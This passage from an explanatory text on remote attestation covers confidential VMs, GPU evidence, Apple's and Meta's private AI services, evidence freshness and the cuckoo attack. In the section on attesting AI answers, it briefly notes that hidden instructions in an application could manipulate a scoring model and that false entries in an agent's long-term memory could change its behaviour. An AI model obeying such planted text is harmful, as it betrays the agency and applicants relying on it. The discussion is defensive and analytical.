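A confidential VM also does little to protect two parties who share it from each other. If the hospital and a research company put data and code in the same VM, the company's code might copy the hospital's records. Thijsman and colleagues address this by running each party's code in a WebAssembly sandbox inside an SEV-SNP VM. A manifest lists the participants, their code and the permitted flows of data. The VM's evidence includes the manifest, so both parties can check these rules before they contribute anything. The design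 does not examine the content of permitted output, so an approved program could still hide patient data in its results.

### An SEV-SNP report, field by field

When the hospital's VM launches, AMD's security processor measures its initial memory with a version of the extend rule. For each page of 4 kilobytes, it computes, in simplified form:

```
new = SHA-384(old || SHA-384(page) || page type || permissions || address)
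```

Including the address prevents the host from loading approved pages in the wrong places. Once the VM is running, its software can request a report and supply 64 bytes to include in it. The report has 672 bytes of signed data, followed by a 512-byte signature field.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `VERSION` | The format of the report |
| `GUEST_SVN` | A security version number that the VM image's publisher chose |
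| `POLICY` | Rules fixed at launch, such as whether the host may debug the VM |
| `FAMILY_ID`, `IMAGE_ID` | Labels that the publisher chose |
| `VMPL` | The privilege level, from 0 to 3, of the software that requested the report |
| `SIGNATURE_ALGO` | The signature algorithm |
| `CURRENT_TCB` | The firmware versions now running |
| `PLATFORM_INFO` | Settings of the physical machine, such as whether each core runs two threads |
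| Key flags | Whether the chip's own key or the cloud provider's key signed the report |
| `REPORT_DATA` | The 64 bytes from the VM, usually including a nonce or a hash of one |
| `MEASUREMENT` | The launch measurement |
| `HOST_DATA` | 32 bytes that the host supplied at launch |
| `ID_KEY_DIGEST`, `AUTHOR_KEY_DIGEST` | Hashes of the publisher's keys, if the publisher signed the image's identity |
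| `REPORT_ID`, `REPORT_ID_MA` | Identifiers for this VM and for any helper VM that may migrate it |
| `REPORTED_TCB` | The firmware versions that the signing key depends on |
| `CHIP_ID` | The chip's identifier, which the provider can hide |
| `COMMITTED_TCB` | The oldest firmware versions the chip will still accept |
| `LAUNCH_TCB` | The firmware versions when the VM launched |
| `SIGNATURE` | The signature over all the fields above |

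A verifier that checked only the signature and `MEASUREMENT` could approve a VM whose `POLICY` allows debugging, which lets the host have the security processor decrypt the VM's memory. The cloud company could then read the patient records, even though the approved software was running on a genuine AMD chip.

A provider can keep the reported firmware version, `REPORTED_TCB`, behind the running version while it updates its servers, so that the signing key and its certificate stay the same. `COMMITTED_TCB` sets a minimum version to prevent rollback. Without this minimum, a host could pass attestation with patched firmware and then return to a flawed version.

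The security processor signs `REPORT_DATA` without checking what it means. If the software in the VM puts the hash of a public key there, the signature shows only that this software supplied the hash. The verifier needs the launch measurement, and often further evidence, to judge whether that software would supply a correct value.

`MEASUREMENT` does not change after launch. TDX has an equivalent launch measurement and four runtime registers that work like TPM registers. The VM's firmware can extend the kernel's hash into one of them, and the kernel can then do the same with the hashes of programs. Someone has to configure the firmware and kernel to record these measurements.

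### The four attestation levels

Many confidential VMs start with only virtual firmware in memory. The firmware then loads a kernel from disk, and the kernel loads everything else. A correct launch measurement may therefore reveal nothing about the hospital's analysis program. Thijsman and colleagues use four attestation levels, which they take from earlier work by Scopelliti and colleagues, to describe how far the evidence reaches:

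| Level | What the evidence covers | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The processor and its security engine | A genuine AMD chip |
| AL2 | The firmware that protects memory and starts the VM, including microcode | Patched AMD firmware and the expected virtual firmware |
| AL3 | The VM's kernel | The approved Linux kernel |
| AL4 | The rest of the software, including services, language runtimes and applications | The analysis program and its libraries |

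According to Thijsman and colleagues, basic attestation of deployed confidential VMs concentrates on AL1 and AL2. One technical reason is that the processor can measure a fixed block of memory at launch, but it can't distinguish programs from the other files a VM later opens. Software inside the VM has to measure those programs, as on a physical computer.

Reaching AL3 can be fairly simple. The publisher can put the hashes of the kernel, its startup files and its command line into the initial memory. The launch measurement covers those hashes, and the firmware refuses to start a kernel that does not match them. To reach AL4, the VM can use a virtual TPM with measured boot and file measurement, but it then has the same problems with long logs and changing reference values as ordinary Linux servers.

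If the host runs the virtual TPM, a malicious host can falsify its registers. Azure's confidential VMs avoid this by running the virtual TPM in virtual firmware inside the VM, at the most privileged level. This firmware puts a hash of data that includes the virtual TPM's attestation key into the processor's report. The verifier can use AMD's or Intel's signature to authenticate that key, and then use the key to check quotes covering the kernel and later software. However, the cloud company supplies the firmware, and the hospital is trying not to trust that company.

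The other reason is commercial practice. Thijsman and colleagues note that cloud companies do not always provide evidence for the whole stack, so customers often learn about the platform and the launch state but little about the code that runs later. A customer needs open formats, and preferably open-source firmware, to check every link. Thijsman and colleagues cite France's cybersecurity agency, among others, as holding that customers need open-source firmware and standard protocols to use confidential computing without trusting the provider.

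### Cloud verification services

Most customers don't read an attestation report byte by byte. They can use a verifier such as Microsoft's Azure Attestation, which checks reports from several kinds of TEE and returns the result as a signed token.

Google's Confidential Space starts a restricted operating system that runs one container, a program bundled with the files it needs. The operator cannot log in to the production version. Google's verifier issues a token that lists the container's hash, whether debugging is on, and the project and account running it. Suppose two hospitals want to compare patient records without showing them to each other. Each can encrypt its records and allow decryption only for a token with the agreed container's hash. Unlike a basic launch report, the token identifies the program that handles the data, but the hospitals have to trust Google's operating system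 to measure the container correctly and Google's verifier to report the result.

With both services, the cloud company verifies its own servers. The hospital could use Intel Trust Authority instead, but on an Intel machine, Intel would then be verifying its own hardware. The hospital could also check the raw evidence itself where the provider makes it available.

### Releasing a disk key

Cloud companies already encrypt the disks they rent out, but if the host does the encrypting, the host also handles the key. Microsoft's *Extending confidential computing protection to your data disks* (2026) describes a private preview from November 2026 in which the confidential VM encrypts its attached data disks itself. The process works like this:

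1. The hospital creates a key in a managed hardware security module, a protected device for storing keys. It attaches a release policy and links the key to the disk.
2. When the VM starts, a program inside it logs in with an identity that the hospital has authorised, and obtains attestation evidence.
3. The key service checks both the identity and the attestation claims against the release policy.
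4. If both pass, the service releases the key material in a form that only the attested VM can decrypt.
5. The program unlocks the disk inside the VM, with standard Linux or Windows disk encryption. The host handles only encrypted data.

A stolen password for the authorised identity is therefore not enough to obtain the key. The thief would also need a VM that satisfies the policy, and how hard that is depends on what the policy requires. Microsoft's standard release policy for confidential VMs has roughly this form:

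```
release the key only if
    verifier         = the chosen Azure Attestation service
    type of TEE      = SEV-SNP virtual machine
    platform status  = Azure-compliant confidential VM
```

The policy keeps the key away from ordinary VMs and from the host, which corresponds to AL1 and AL2. It doesn't check the kernel or the application, so someone who had stolen the identity could start a new confidential VM with malicious software and still get the key. The hospital can prevent this by adding conditions on the VM's software measurements, but it then has to update the policy whenever that software changes.

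The hospital controls the release policy, but Microsoft runs the key service and the verifier that enforce it. A hospital that does not trust Microsoft at all would have to keep the key and appraise the evidence on its own premises.

An outage at either service could also leave a restarted VM unable to open its disk. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* (2026) announced a preview of local sealing, which lets a confidential VM restore its encrypted state without contacting either one. As with a sealed disk key on a laptop, the VM could presumably keep restoring its state even after its software is found to be flawed.

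### Attaching a device to a confidential VM

Network cards, disks and GPUs normally read and write a computer's memory directly. They cannot do this with a confidential VM, because the processor blocks all outside access to the VM's private memory. The usual workaround is a bounce buffer, an area of unprotected memory. The VM copies data there, encrypting it first if it is secret, and the device reads it from there. The copying takes time and occupies the processor.

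A VM must verify what a device is before it can safely give the device direct access. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF, defines a small attestation exchange between a device and the component checking it. The two agree on algorithms, and the device sends its certificate chain. The checking component sends a nonce, and the device signs it together with measurements of its firmware and configuration. The device and the checking component can then agree on keys for an encrypted session.

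SPDM doesn't determine which VM may use the device. That is the job of the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), from the group that maintains the PCI Express connection standard:

1. The host assigns one of the device's interfaces to the VM.
2. A trusted component on the processor's side, such as Intel's TDX module, opens an SPDM session with the device and sets up encryption on the link between them.
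3. It tells the device to lock the interface's configuration.
4. The VM receives the device's certificates, measurements and a description of the locked interface. It appraises them or passes them to a verifier.
5. If the VM accepts the device, the interface moves to a running state, and the device can access the VM's private memory directly.

If the host later changes the locked configuration, the interface moves to an error state and loses this access.

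On 18 November 2026, Microsoft demonstrated TDISP with Azure Boost, its own networking and storage hardware, attached to a confidential VM on a sixth-generation Intel Xeon processor. The connection carried up to 400 gigabits per second without a bounce buffer. Microsoft calls the demonstration an industry first. The system ties the device's configuration and access policies to the VM's launch measurement.

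A device that can access a VM's private memory becomes part of the VM's trusted computing base. In Microsoft's demonstration, the device belongs to the cloud company, which the VM is supposed to keep out of that memory.

### Combining processor and GPU evidence

An AI model's data is held much of the time in the memory of a GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. NVIDIA has built confidential computing into its data-centre GPUs since the H100. Each of these GPUs has its own attestation key, with a certificate that can be traced to NVIDIA.

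In a typical confidential VM, the processor first provides evidence about the VM, including the GPU driver if the evidence extends that far. The driver then opens an SPDM session with the GPU and requests signed measurements. A verifier compares these with NVIDIA's reference values, and the owner releases the key to the model or the data only after this check passes.

A verifier needs evidence about the driver as well as the GPU, because a valid GPU report shows only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere, not which VM is using it. A malicious driver could forward a genuine GPU's report and send the patient records elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* calls the official driver the root of trust for attesting the GPU. It therefore advises customers to turn on Secure Boot, so that the VM loads only drivers signed by the publisher of its operating system.

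Large models run on many GPUs at once. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) describes a technology preview on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 36 processors and 72 GPUs. Microsoft designed its November demonstration around one node of that rack, with four GPUs running a model of 397 billion parameters. The verifier receives a platform token with measurements of the platform firmware, a tenant token with measurements of the host kernel, and measurements of firmware and configuration from each GPU. It checks:

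- the signatures, which lead to an NVIDIA root certificate
- the challenges, to exclude old evidence
- the binding between the platform and tenant tokens
- each GPU's measurements against NVIDIA's known-good values
- whether all four GPUs are in the required confidential mode.

Binding the tokens together prevents someone from combining a good platform's token with a kernel measurement from another machine. Checking every GPU matters because the model's data is divided among all four, so one compromised GPU could leak part of it.

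The preview gives the customer the physical machine without a hypervisor, so the customer's own host operating system is part of the trusted computing base. The startup firmware and the management controller are outside it, because the machine begins a new chain of measurements after the firmware finishes. NVIDIA makes both the processors and the GPUs, so someone who compromised NVIDIA's root key could falsify all the evidence. The demonstration leaves out most of the rack, where the links between 72 GPUs would need the same protection.

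### What the protection costs

Encrypting memory takes time, but it slows most calculations only slightly. Microsoft's *Closing the Azure Confidential VM Performance Gap with Intel® TDX* (2026) reports a comparison by Intel between confidential and ordinary Azure VMs. Both kinds had 16 virtual processors, 64 gigabytes of memory and the same generation of Intel chip, and Intel ran each test three times.

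| Workload | Confidential VM's performance, compared with an ordinary VM |
|---|---|
| Processor benchmarks (SPEC CPU 2017) | 97% to 99% |
| Web server running WordPress | 97% |
| PostgreSQL database | 86% |

The database probably did worse because it moves more data in and out of the VM. Intel plans to repeat that test with a faster network path. These figures come from companies that sell confidential VMs, but Thijsman and colleagues also found a modest overhead for SEV-SNP in all their tests. Their WebAssembly sandbox slowed some programs much more, roughly doubling the running time of those that access scattered memory locations.

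Attestation can also become a bottleneck. Thijsman and colleagues found that when many clients requested reports at once, the delay grew in proportion to the number of clients, because the hardware handles requests one at a time. A service with many users would therefore do better to attest once and reuse the result for a while than to request a new report for each message.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

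An AI service has to decrypt a request to answer it, so its users normally depend on the company's promise not to keep or read what they send. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone receives a list of available servers, checks their certificates, and compares their attested software measurements with a public transparency log. It encrypts the request's key only for servers that pass, so the load balancers that route the request cannot read it.

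Apple also tries to prevent attackers from targeting a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and each request uses a one-time credential that does not identify the user. Someone who had physically compromised one server would therefore get a small, unpredictable share of requests rather than those of a chosen person.

The phone can verify that a server has an Apple certificate and has attested to running software listed in the log. It can't verify directly that the server deletes the request afterwards, so someone has to establish that by examining the software. Apple publishes the program files for every production release, but source code for only some components. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log and running a release on a Mac. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after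 adding it to the log, so a phone may send data to software that no outsider has yet been able to examine.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of the security company's researchers received $150,000 for a path traversal vulnerability in PCC. This type of flaw typically lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The transparency log could not have revealed it, because the flaw was in the published code.

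Apple makes the servers' chips, the software, the log and the phone that checks them, so a user who thought Apple might deliberately cheat would still have to trust it for all of these. Apple inspects and photographs the server components before use, and an outside observer monitors part of the process. Ernst & Young examined the company's claims about its controls over PCC provisioning from May 2025 to April 2026, in a report published by Apple (2026). Users can't repeat these inspections, so they have to rely on the auditor and the observer.

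In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to servers it does not own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version on Google Cloud that uses Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base and subjects it to the same publication rules, rather than relying on TDX alone to keep Google out. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say Apple and Google built an open-source host stack for this purpose.

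Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, at least two roots of trust from independent companies must support the software attestation, so stealing one manufacturer's root key would not be enough to falsify it. Apple phased in the protections during a summer preview, so early users could not assume that all of them were in place. Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that Apple shows users a notice for features that use Google's cloud.

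### Meta's Private Processing and Google's alternative

Meta's Private Processing, announced in 2025, handles AI features in WhatsApp such as message summaries. It runs on AMD confidential VMs and NVIDIA GPUs instead of Meta-designed hardware. WhatsApp sends requests through another company's relay, asks for attestation evidence when it connects, and compares the VM's measurement with a ledger that a third party keeps. Meta also committed to letting researchers inspect the software images.

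Apple could simply issue its own certificate for a false server, but Meta can't because its system relies on AMD's and NVIDIA's keys. Meta does, however, write the WhatsApp app that performs the check, and the machines are in Meta's data centres. A matching measurement also doesn't prove that the app is connected to the attested VM, and relay attacks on Meta's protocol exploit this gap.

Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own chips, offered outsiders less to check at launch. Google relied on an external auditor's review of the design and promised more attestation later.

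| Service | What the user's device can check | What outside researchers can check | What users take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC, on Apple's servers | The server's certificate, and that its attested software is in the public log | The log, program files and some source code | Apple's hardware, inspections and the phone's own software |
| Apple PCC, on Google Cloud | That Apple approved the attested software | The program files and host stack, and the hardware ledger | That the independent manufacturers are not all compromised, and Apple's software |
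| Meta Private Processing | That a genuine TEE signed the evidence, and that the measurement is in the ledger | The ledger and the software images that Meta provides | AMD, NVIDIA, physical security at Meta and the WhatsApp app |
| Google Private AI Compute, at launch | No public software measurement | An external auditor reviewed the design | Google and its auditor |

In each service with attestation, the app or phone checks the attestation automatically. To confirm that it did, a user would have to examine the app or phone software, or rely on someone who had.

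### Attesting how an AI system produced an answer

Attestation can also create a record for someone who was not present when a model ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the model and rules it declared.

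In Bicakci's design, the model runs in a TEE and produces a signed, timestamped bundle for each application. The bundle contains a hash of the original file, a hash of the cleaned text that the model received, measurements of the model and rules, and the evaluation. An auditor can confirm that the agency used the approved versions and did not change the score afterwards. The cleaning, which removes hidden text and records suspicious instructions, happens outside the TEE, so an auditor with the original file would have to repeat the cleaning to confirm that the agency had not removed something important.

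The bundle cannot show that the score was fair or correct. It also cannot show that the application did not manipulate the model, because a well-hidden instruction would leave every software measurement unchanged. Attestation has the same limit for AI agents that act on what they read. At the 2026 summit, Raghu Yeluri of Intel warned that an agent could run the right code while an attacker gradually changed its behaviour through false entries in its long-term memory.

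## How current the evidence is, and what happens between checks

The hospital may send records to its rented server for hours after the server passes attestation. The hospital has to decide what to assume has happened on the server since the last check, which is harder if the server is often out of contact.

### Three ways to date evidence

Birkholz and colleagues describe three methods in RFC 9334: timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers.

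With timestamps, the attester includes the current time in the evidence it signs. The verifier subtracts that time from the time on its own clock and compares the difference with a limit in its policy. The attester doesn't need to hear from the verifier first, so this works over a one-way link. But the two clocks must agree to within a known error, and malicious software must not be able to set the attester's clock. Many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to rely on the operating system's untrusted clock.

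With a nonce, only the verifier needs a clock. If it sends the nonce at 12:00:00 and gets the answer at 12:00:02, the attester must have signed the evidence within those two seconds. Every check requires a message in each direction, and the verifier has to store each nonce until the answer arrives.

With epoch identifiers, a distributor sends a new identifier to all the attesters and verifiers at regular intervals. Attesters include the latest identifier in their evidence, and verifiers check that it is recent. Only the distributor needs a clock, and a verifier can use the same identifier for thousands of machines. However, someone who controls a network link can delay the identifiers, even if they are signed to prevent forgery. A verifier that is still waiting for the new identifier will accept evidence with the old one, even if an attacker has compromised the attester since it produced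 that evidence.

New identifiers don't reach everyone at once, so a verifier should accept several recent ones, which Birkholz and colleagues call an epoch window. The window grows in proportion to the delay between the first and last recipients, and shrinks as epochs get longer. Roughly:

```
identifiers to accept = 1 + (delay / length of an epoch), rounded up
```

With ten-minute epochs and a delay of two seconds, the verifier accepts two identifiers. If some machines can be out of contact for 80 minutes, it has to accept nine, and the oldest could be 90 minutes old. Longer epochs would reduce the number of identifiers but would not make the evidence any newer.

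A system can also combine nonces and timestamps. If the attester has a tamper-proof clock that shows the wrong time, one exchange with a nonce can establish the difference between the clocks, and timestamps are enough after that.

### A fresh signature can cover an old measurement

All three methods date only the signature, and the measurements under it may be weeks older. To deal with this, the attester can report how long before signing it took each measurement. The verifier can then calculate an upper limit:

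```
age of measurement ≤ (time of appraisal − time nonce was sent)
                   + (time of signing − time of measurement)
```

The verifier's clock measures the first difference and the attester's clock measures the second, so the clocks don't have to agree. For a server that took its boot measurements three weeks ago, the limit is a few seconds plus three weeks. The verifier has to trust the attester to report the second difference correctly.

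An old boot measurement still correctly identifies the kernel that the server started, though not any later changes to it in memory.

### Altered after one check and restored before the next

Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one form, in which an attacker compromises a device after it passes attestation and before its owner uses it. In the other form, the attacker alters the device and restores it before the next check.

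*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's energy use. An attacker replaces a sensor's software with a version that reports false readings, then puts the original back just before the daily attestation. The attacker doesn't need to know the schedule, because the malware can erase itself when it detects an attestation request.

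A TPM makes the second form harder, because deleting a measured program doesn't remove its hash from the register. The attacker has to avoid measurement or restart the machine. Small devices without a TPM often just hash their program memory when a verifier asks, so a device passes if its original program is restored before the check.

Checking more often helps, but it takes up much of the processor's time. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculate that hashing 4 kilobytes on a typical small processor takes 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second. If the fastest malware needs a million cycles to arrive, do its work and erase itself, the device must leave less than a million cycles between measurements to be sure of detecting it. The device's normal work then gets under 22% of the processor's time.

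### RATA: recording the last change

Their alternative, RATA, adds a small circuit that detects any write to program memory and stores the time in a location that software can read but not change. The attestation covers this record, which shows the verifier how long the program has been in its present state. Malware must write to program memory to erase itself, and that write updates the record again.

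Few small devices have a secure clock, so a second version uses the verifier's challenges instead. The circuit replaces its stored challenge with the new one only if program memory has changed since the last attestation. Suppose a sensor passes on Monday and the verifier notes the stored challenge. If the sensor returns the same stored challenge on Tuesday, its program didn't change in between. If the stored challenge is different, the program changed, but the verifier can't tell when. The device must check that each challenge comes from the verifier, or malware could feed Monday's challenge back to the device and restore the old record.

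Both versions add less than 5% to the processor's circuitry. They can also save time, because a verifier that already knows the program only needs the device to attest the 32-byte record. For a 4-kilobyte program, attesting the record is about ten times faster than hashing everything.

RATA also helps with malware that moves between devices to avoid being checked. Suppose one infusion pump has been unchanged since 9:00 and another since 9:20, and the verifier sent its requests at 10:00 and 10:05. If both pumps pass, they both had approved software from 9:20 to 10:00, so the malware was on neither pump during that period.

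RATA covers only program memory and excludes attacks on the hardware. Because someone could have reprogrammed the device through a cable, it also updates the record at every restart, which makes a power cut look the same as an attack.

### Control-flow attestation: recording the path a program takes

An attacker can also misuse a program without changing its code. Suppose a syringe pump's program checks the dose and then starts the motor. A flaw might let an attacker overwrite an address in memory so that the program skips the check and jumps to the code that starts the motor. Every hash of the code would still match, and RATA's record would not change.

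Control-flow attestation records the jumps a program makes while it runs. Protected hardware or software keeps the log and signs it together with the verifier's challenge. The verifier then checks whether the program could legitimately have taken that path. *C-FLAT* (2016), the first such design, used a syringe pump as its test case.

C-FLAT combined all the jumps into one hash, much as a TPM register does. This keeps the evidence small, but the verifier has to work out which path produced the hash. A program with 20 independent two-way choices has more than a million paths. Most later designs therefore send the full log, which can be too large for a small device to store or transmit. *SpecCFA* (Caulfield, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) shortens the log by letting the verifier name the sequences of jumps it expects most often. The device replaces each of these with a short symbol, which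 the verifier can expand. In several tests this cut storage and transmission by a factor of ten or more.

A compromised device might not send a log that would reveal the compromise. To prevent this, some designs pause the program whenever the log fills up and resume it only after the verifier confirms receipt. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) measured the resulting delay on four programs, with a 100-millisecond round trip to the verifier. The paper's own design, CARAMEL, splits the log in two so that the program can fill one half while the device sends the other.

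| Design | Extra running time, compared with sending logs without guaranteed delivery |
|---|---|
| ACFA, which waits after every report | 49% to 71% |
| CARAMEL with a 2-kilobyte log | 25% to 41% |
| CARAMEL with a 4-kilobyte log | 16% to 23% |

If no verifier answers, CARAMEL also has to stop once both halves are full. At 4 bytes per jump, a 4-kilobyte log holds about a thousand jumps, which even a slow processor can make in a fraction of a second. A machine out of contact for 80 minutes would spend nearly all of that time waiting.

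One way around this is to check the path on the machine itself. *HPCCFA* (2026) does this for enclaves, using counters already built into processors, and assumes that the enclave's software has flaws but the TEE does not. *RunPBA* (Cirne, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) uses a new security feature of Arm's small processors to block illegitimate jumps, with average slowdowns of 1% and 4.7% in benchmarks. When the check runs on the machine, the verifier has to trust the machine to identify legitimate paths correctly.

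Phone attestation currently covers an app only up to the moment it loads, according to Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues (2026) in *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times*. Recording an app's behaviour from a separate process is slow because the processor has to keep switching between the two processes. The researchers put the recorder in a protected region inside the app's own process, which reduced the overhead of control-flow recording by a factor of roughly 30 to 55. Their design relies on the phone's ordinary attestation to show that the kernel is sound.

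Even a complete log of jumps may not reveal that an attacker has changed the pump's dose from 2 millilitres to 20, because the program may follow the same path. Some designs also log the program's inputs to reveal such changes. Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, point out that the evidence is useful only if the verifier can analyse it, a requirement that most research has overlooked. They consider it an open problem to extend the hardware-based designs from small devices to more complex computers. The hospital's server is therefore unlikely to offer full control-flow evidence soon.

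### Ten minutes of contact in every ninety

Suppose a verifier can reach a machine for only 10 minutes in every 90, as might happen with a computer in low orbit. It can send many nonces during those 10 minutes, but the machine then goes unobserved for 80. Over a day, that makes 16 contacts and a total of 21 hours and 20 minutes without observation. If one contact fails, the gap grows to 170 minutes.

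Anyone who knows the orbit can also predict these gaps, so malware can act for more than an hour and restore the machine before the next contact. A relying party that acts on the last result just before that contact depends on evidence at least 80 minutes old.

Distance adds a delay that no protocol can remove, because signals travel no faster than light.

| Location of the machine | Age of evidence on arrival | Shortest time from nonce to answer |
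|---|---|---|
| Low orbit, 550 kilometres up | 2 to 9 milliseconds | 4 to 18 milliseconds |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |

The range for low orbit runs from a satellite directly overhead to one on the horizon. The range for Mars reflects its changing distance from Earth.

In low orbit, the signal delay hardly matters beside an 80-minute gap in contact. On Mars, the delay limits what a relying party can do even with continuous contact. If the hospital released a key as soon as good evidence arrived from Mars, the key could reach the machine 45 minutes after the machine signed the evidence. Using timestamps instead of a nonce would save the outbound trip, but the evidence would still be up to 22 minutes old on arrival. Epoch identifiers would have to travel out and come back in the evidence, so a verifier using one-minute epochs would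 need to accept identifiers from about 46 epochs.

RATA suits this situation well because the verifier could ask for the record at each contact and learn that the program had not changed at any point in the 80 minutes. To check the machine's other behaviour, the verifier needs evidence that the machine collected between contacts.

### Checks without a live verifier

A machine can measure itself, date its own evidence, number its reports or restart itself without a verifier's help. Each method makes its own demands on the machine:

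| Method | What it assumes about the clock | What it assumes about storage |
|---|---|---|
| Self-measurement, stored for later | Software can read the clock but not set it | A protected key; the records can be in ordinary memory |
| Self-measurement, sent at once | A protected clock or timer | A protected key and a secret schedule |
| One-way attestation | A protected clock, tied to real time at least once | A protected key; the evidence can be in ordinary memory |
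| Signed counter | No clock | A protected key and a stored count that nobody can turn back |
| Watchdog | A timer that software cannot stop or extend | A sound copy of the software to restart from |

### Self-measurement on a schedule

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, separate measuring from collecting. The device hashes its memory at scheduled times and stores a record of each result:

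```
record = time, H(memory), MAC(key, time || H(memory))
```

The MAC, or message authentication code, is a keyed checksum such as HMAC. Malware can't use the key, so it can delete or damage a record but can't forge one. The verifier knows the schedule and will notice a missing record, so the records need no protected storage.

The device reuses a fixed number of slots, so the verifier has to collect the records before new ones overwrite them. With a measurement every 5 minutes and a contact every 90 minutes, the device needs 18 slots. At 72 bytes per record, that is under 1.3 kilobytes. Doubling the number of slots would allow for one missed contact.

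The longest unobserved period falls from 80 minutes to 5, but the verifier still detects an infection only at the next contact. Malware can also avoid detection by running only between measurements if the schedule is predictable. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals, calculated from the secret key and hidden from the device's ordinary software, although fast malware might still escape detection.

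The clock has to be read-only because malware could otherwise reset it to hide an infection. Suppose malware arrives at 12:01 and the 12:05 measurement detects it. The malware deletes that record, sets the clock back to 12:01 and leaves. When the clock reaches 12:05 again, the device makes a clean record. Later the malware returns and corrects the clock, and the verifier finds a complete set of good records.

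Measuring also takes time, which Carpent and colleagues estimate at 7 seconds for 10 kilobytes on a slow processor. The device can do nothing else during that time. Letting urgent tasks interrupt a measurement would help, but malware could then interrupt every measurement and falsely report an urgent task as the cause.

SeED, another self-measurement design, has the device send each report to the verifier immediately, at times that are hard to predict. This can reveal an infection sooner when the link is up. If the link is down, a report may be lost, and the verifier can't easily tell whether it was lost or malware suppressed it. Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, found that some protocols treat a silent device as compromised, while others report it separately as unresponsive. A machine that is normally silent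 for 80 minutes needs the second approach.

Neighbouring machines can sometimes monitor one another. In a scheme called DARPA, which Hsu and colleagues summarise, devices exchange regular heartbeat messages and report any neighbour that stops sending them. The assumption is that a physical attack takes time, so an attacker would have to take the device offline for long enough that its neighbours notice.

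### One-way attestation and signed counters

A machine with a protected clock can sign dated evidence without waiting for a nonce. Birkholz and colleagues point to a draft protocol for this, Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation, which ties the TPM's internal clock to real time in three steps. The TPM signs its clock value, a trusted time service adds the real time and signs the result, and the TPM signs the service's answer with its new clock value. If the two clock values are 2 seconds apart, the verifier can match the TPM's clock to real time to within 2 seconds.

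After that, the machine can send or store evidence at any time, and anyone can check it later. But the machine has to repeat the exchange from time to time because the TPM's clock drifts. If the clock gains 2 seconds a day, it will be a minute fast after a month. The clock also stops when the TPM loses power, so after a shutdown the machine must repeat the exchange before anyone can rely on its timestamps.

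A signed counter lets a verifier detect missing reports without a clock. The protected hardware adds one to the counter for each report and includes the number in the signed data. If the verifier receives reports 41, 42 and 44, it can tell that 43 is missing. The numbers don't show when the machine made each report, and a machine that makes no reports leaves no gap in the numbers. The count must also survive a loss of power, or an attacker could turn the machine off and start again from an old number.

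TPM 2.0 quotes already include a count of the TPM's resets, which helps detect an attack missed by measured boot. Suppose an attacker restarts a machine with malicious software just after one contact ends, then restarts it with the approved software before the next. The registers look normal at both contacts, but the count has risen by two. The count doesn't show what ran in between, so the verifier's owner needs a record of planned restarts to compare it with.

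### Watchdogs that restart the machine

The methods above only help a verifier find out about an attack afterwards, but a watchdog can end an attack while the machine is out of contact. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer in protected hardware that forces a restart unless it regularly receives a recent good attestation result. They propose it against malware that blocks restarts to keep the machine's owner from installing updates.

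The timer must run longer than the longest normal gap. For the machine with 80-minute gaps, a 90-minute timer would restart a healthy machine the first time it missed a contact. To tolerate one missed contact, the timer must run for more than 170 minutes, which gives an attacker nearly three hours. Someone who jams the link can also force the machine to restart repeatedly.

A verifier on the machine could renew the timer between contacts. It would need its own protected hardware, and its reference values and policy would be only as recent as the last contact. A restart helps only if the machine returns to sound software. It removes malware that exists only in memory, but the flaw that let the malware in remains, and the attacker can use it again.

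## Tying evidence to the connection and to the right machine

Fresh, correctly signed evidence can still come from the wrong computer. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) described this problem and named it the cuckoo attack.

### The cuckoo attack

Parno imagines someone who wants to check a computer with a trusted phone before typing a password into it. Malware on the computer forwards the phone's challenge to another computer that the attacker owns. The attacker's computer has a genuine TPM and runs the approved software. Its TPM signs a quote, and the malware passes the quote back to the phone.

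| What the phone checks | Why the check passes |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain | The attacker's TPM is genuine, so the chain leads to its manufacturer |
| Signature | That TPM made the signature |
| Nonce | The malware forwarded the nonce, and the TPM signed it after the phone sent it |
| Measurements | The attacker's computer runs the approved software |

All four results correctly describe the attacker's computer, but the quote contains nothing about the computer in front of the user. Credential activation would also pass, because the attacker's TPM holds both keys. The user then types the password into the infected computer.

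Parno shows that disconnecting the computer from the network does not stop the attack. An attacker who has already extracted the second TPM's private key can give the malware that key, the certificate and a list of good register values. The malware can then answer without a network.

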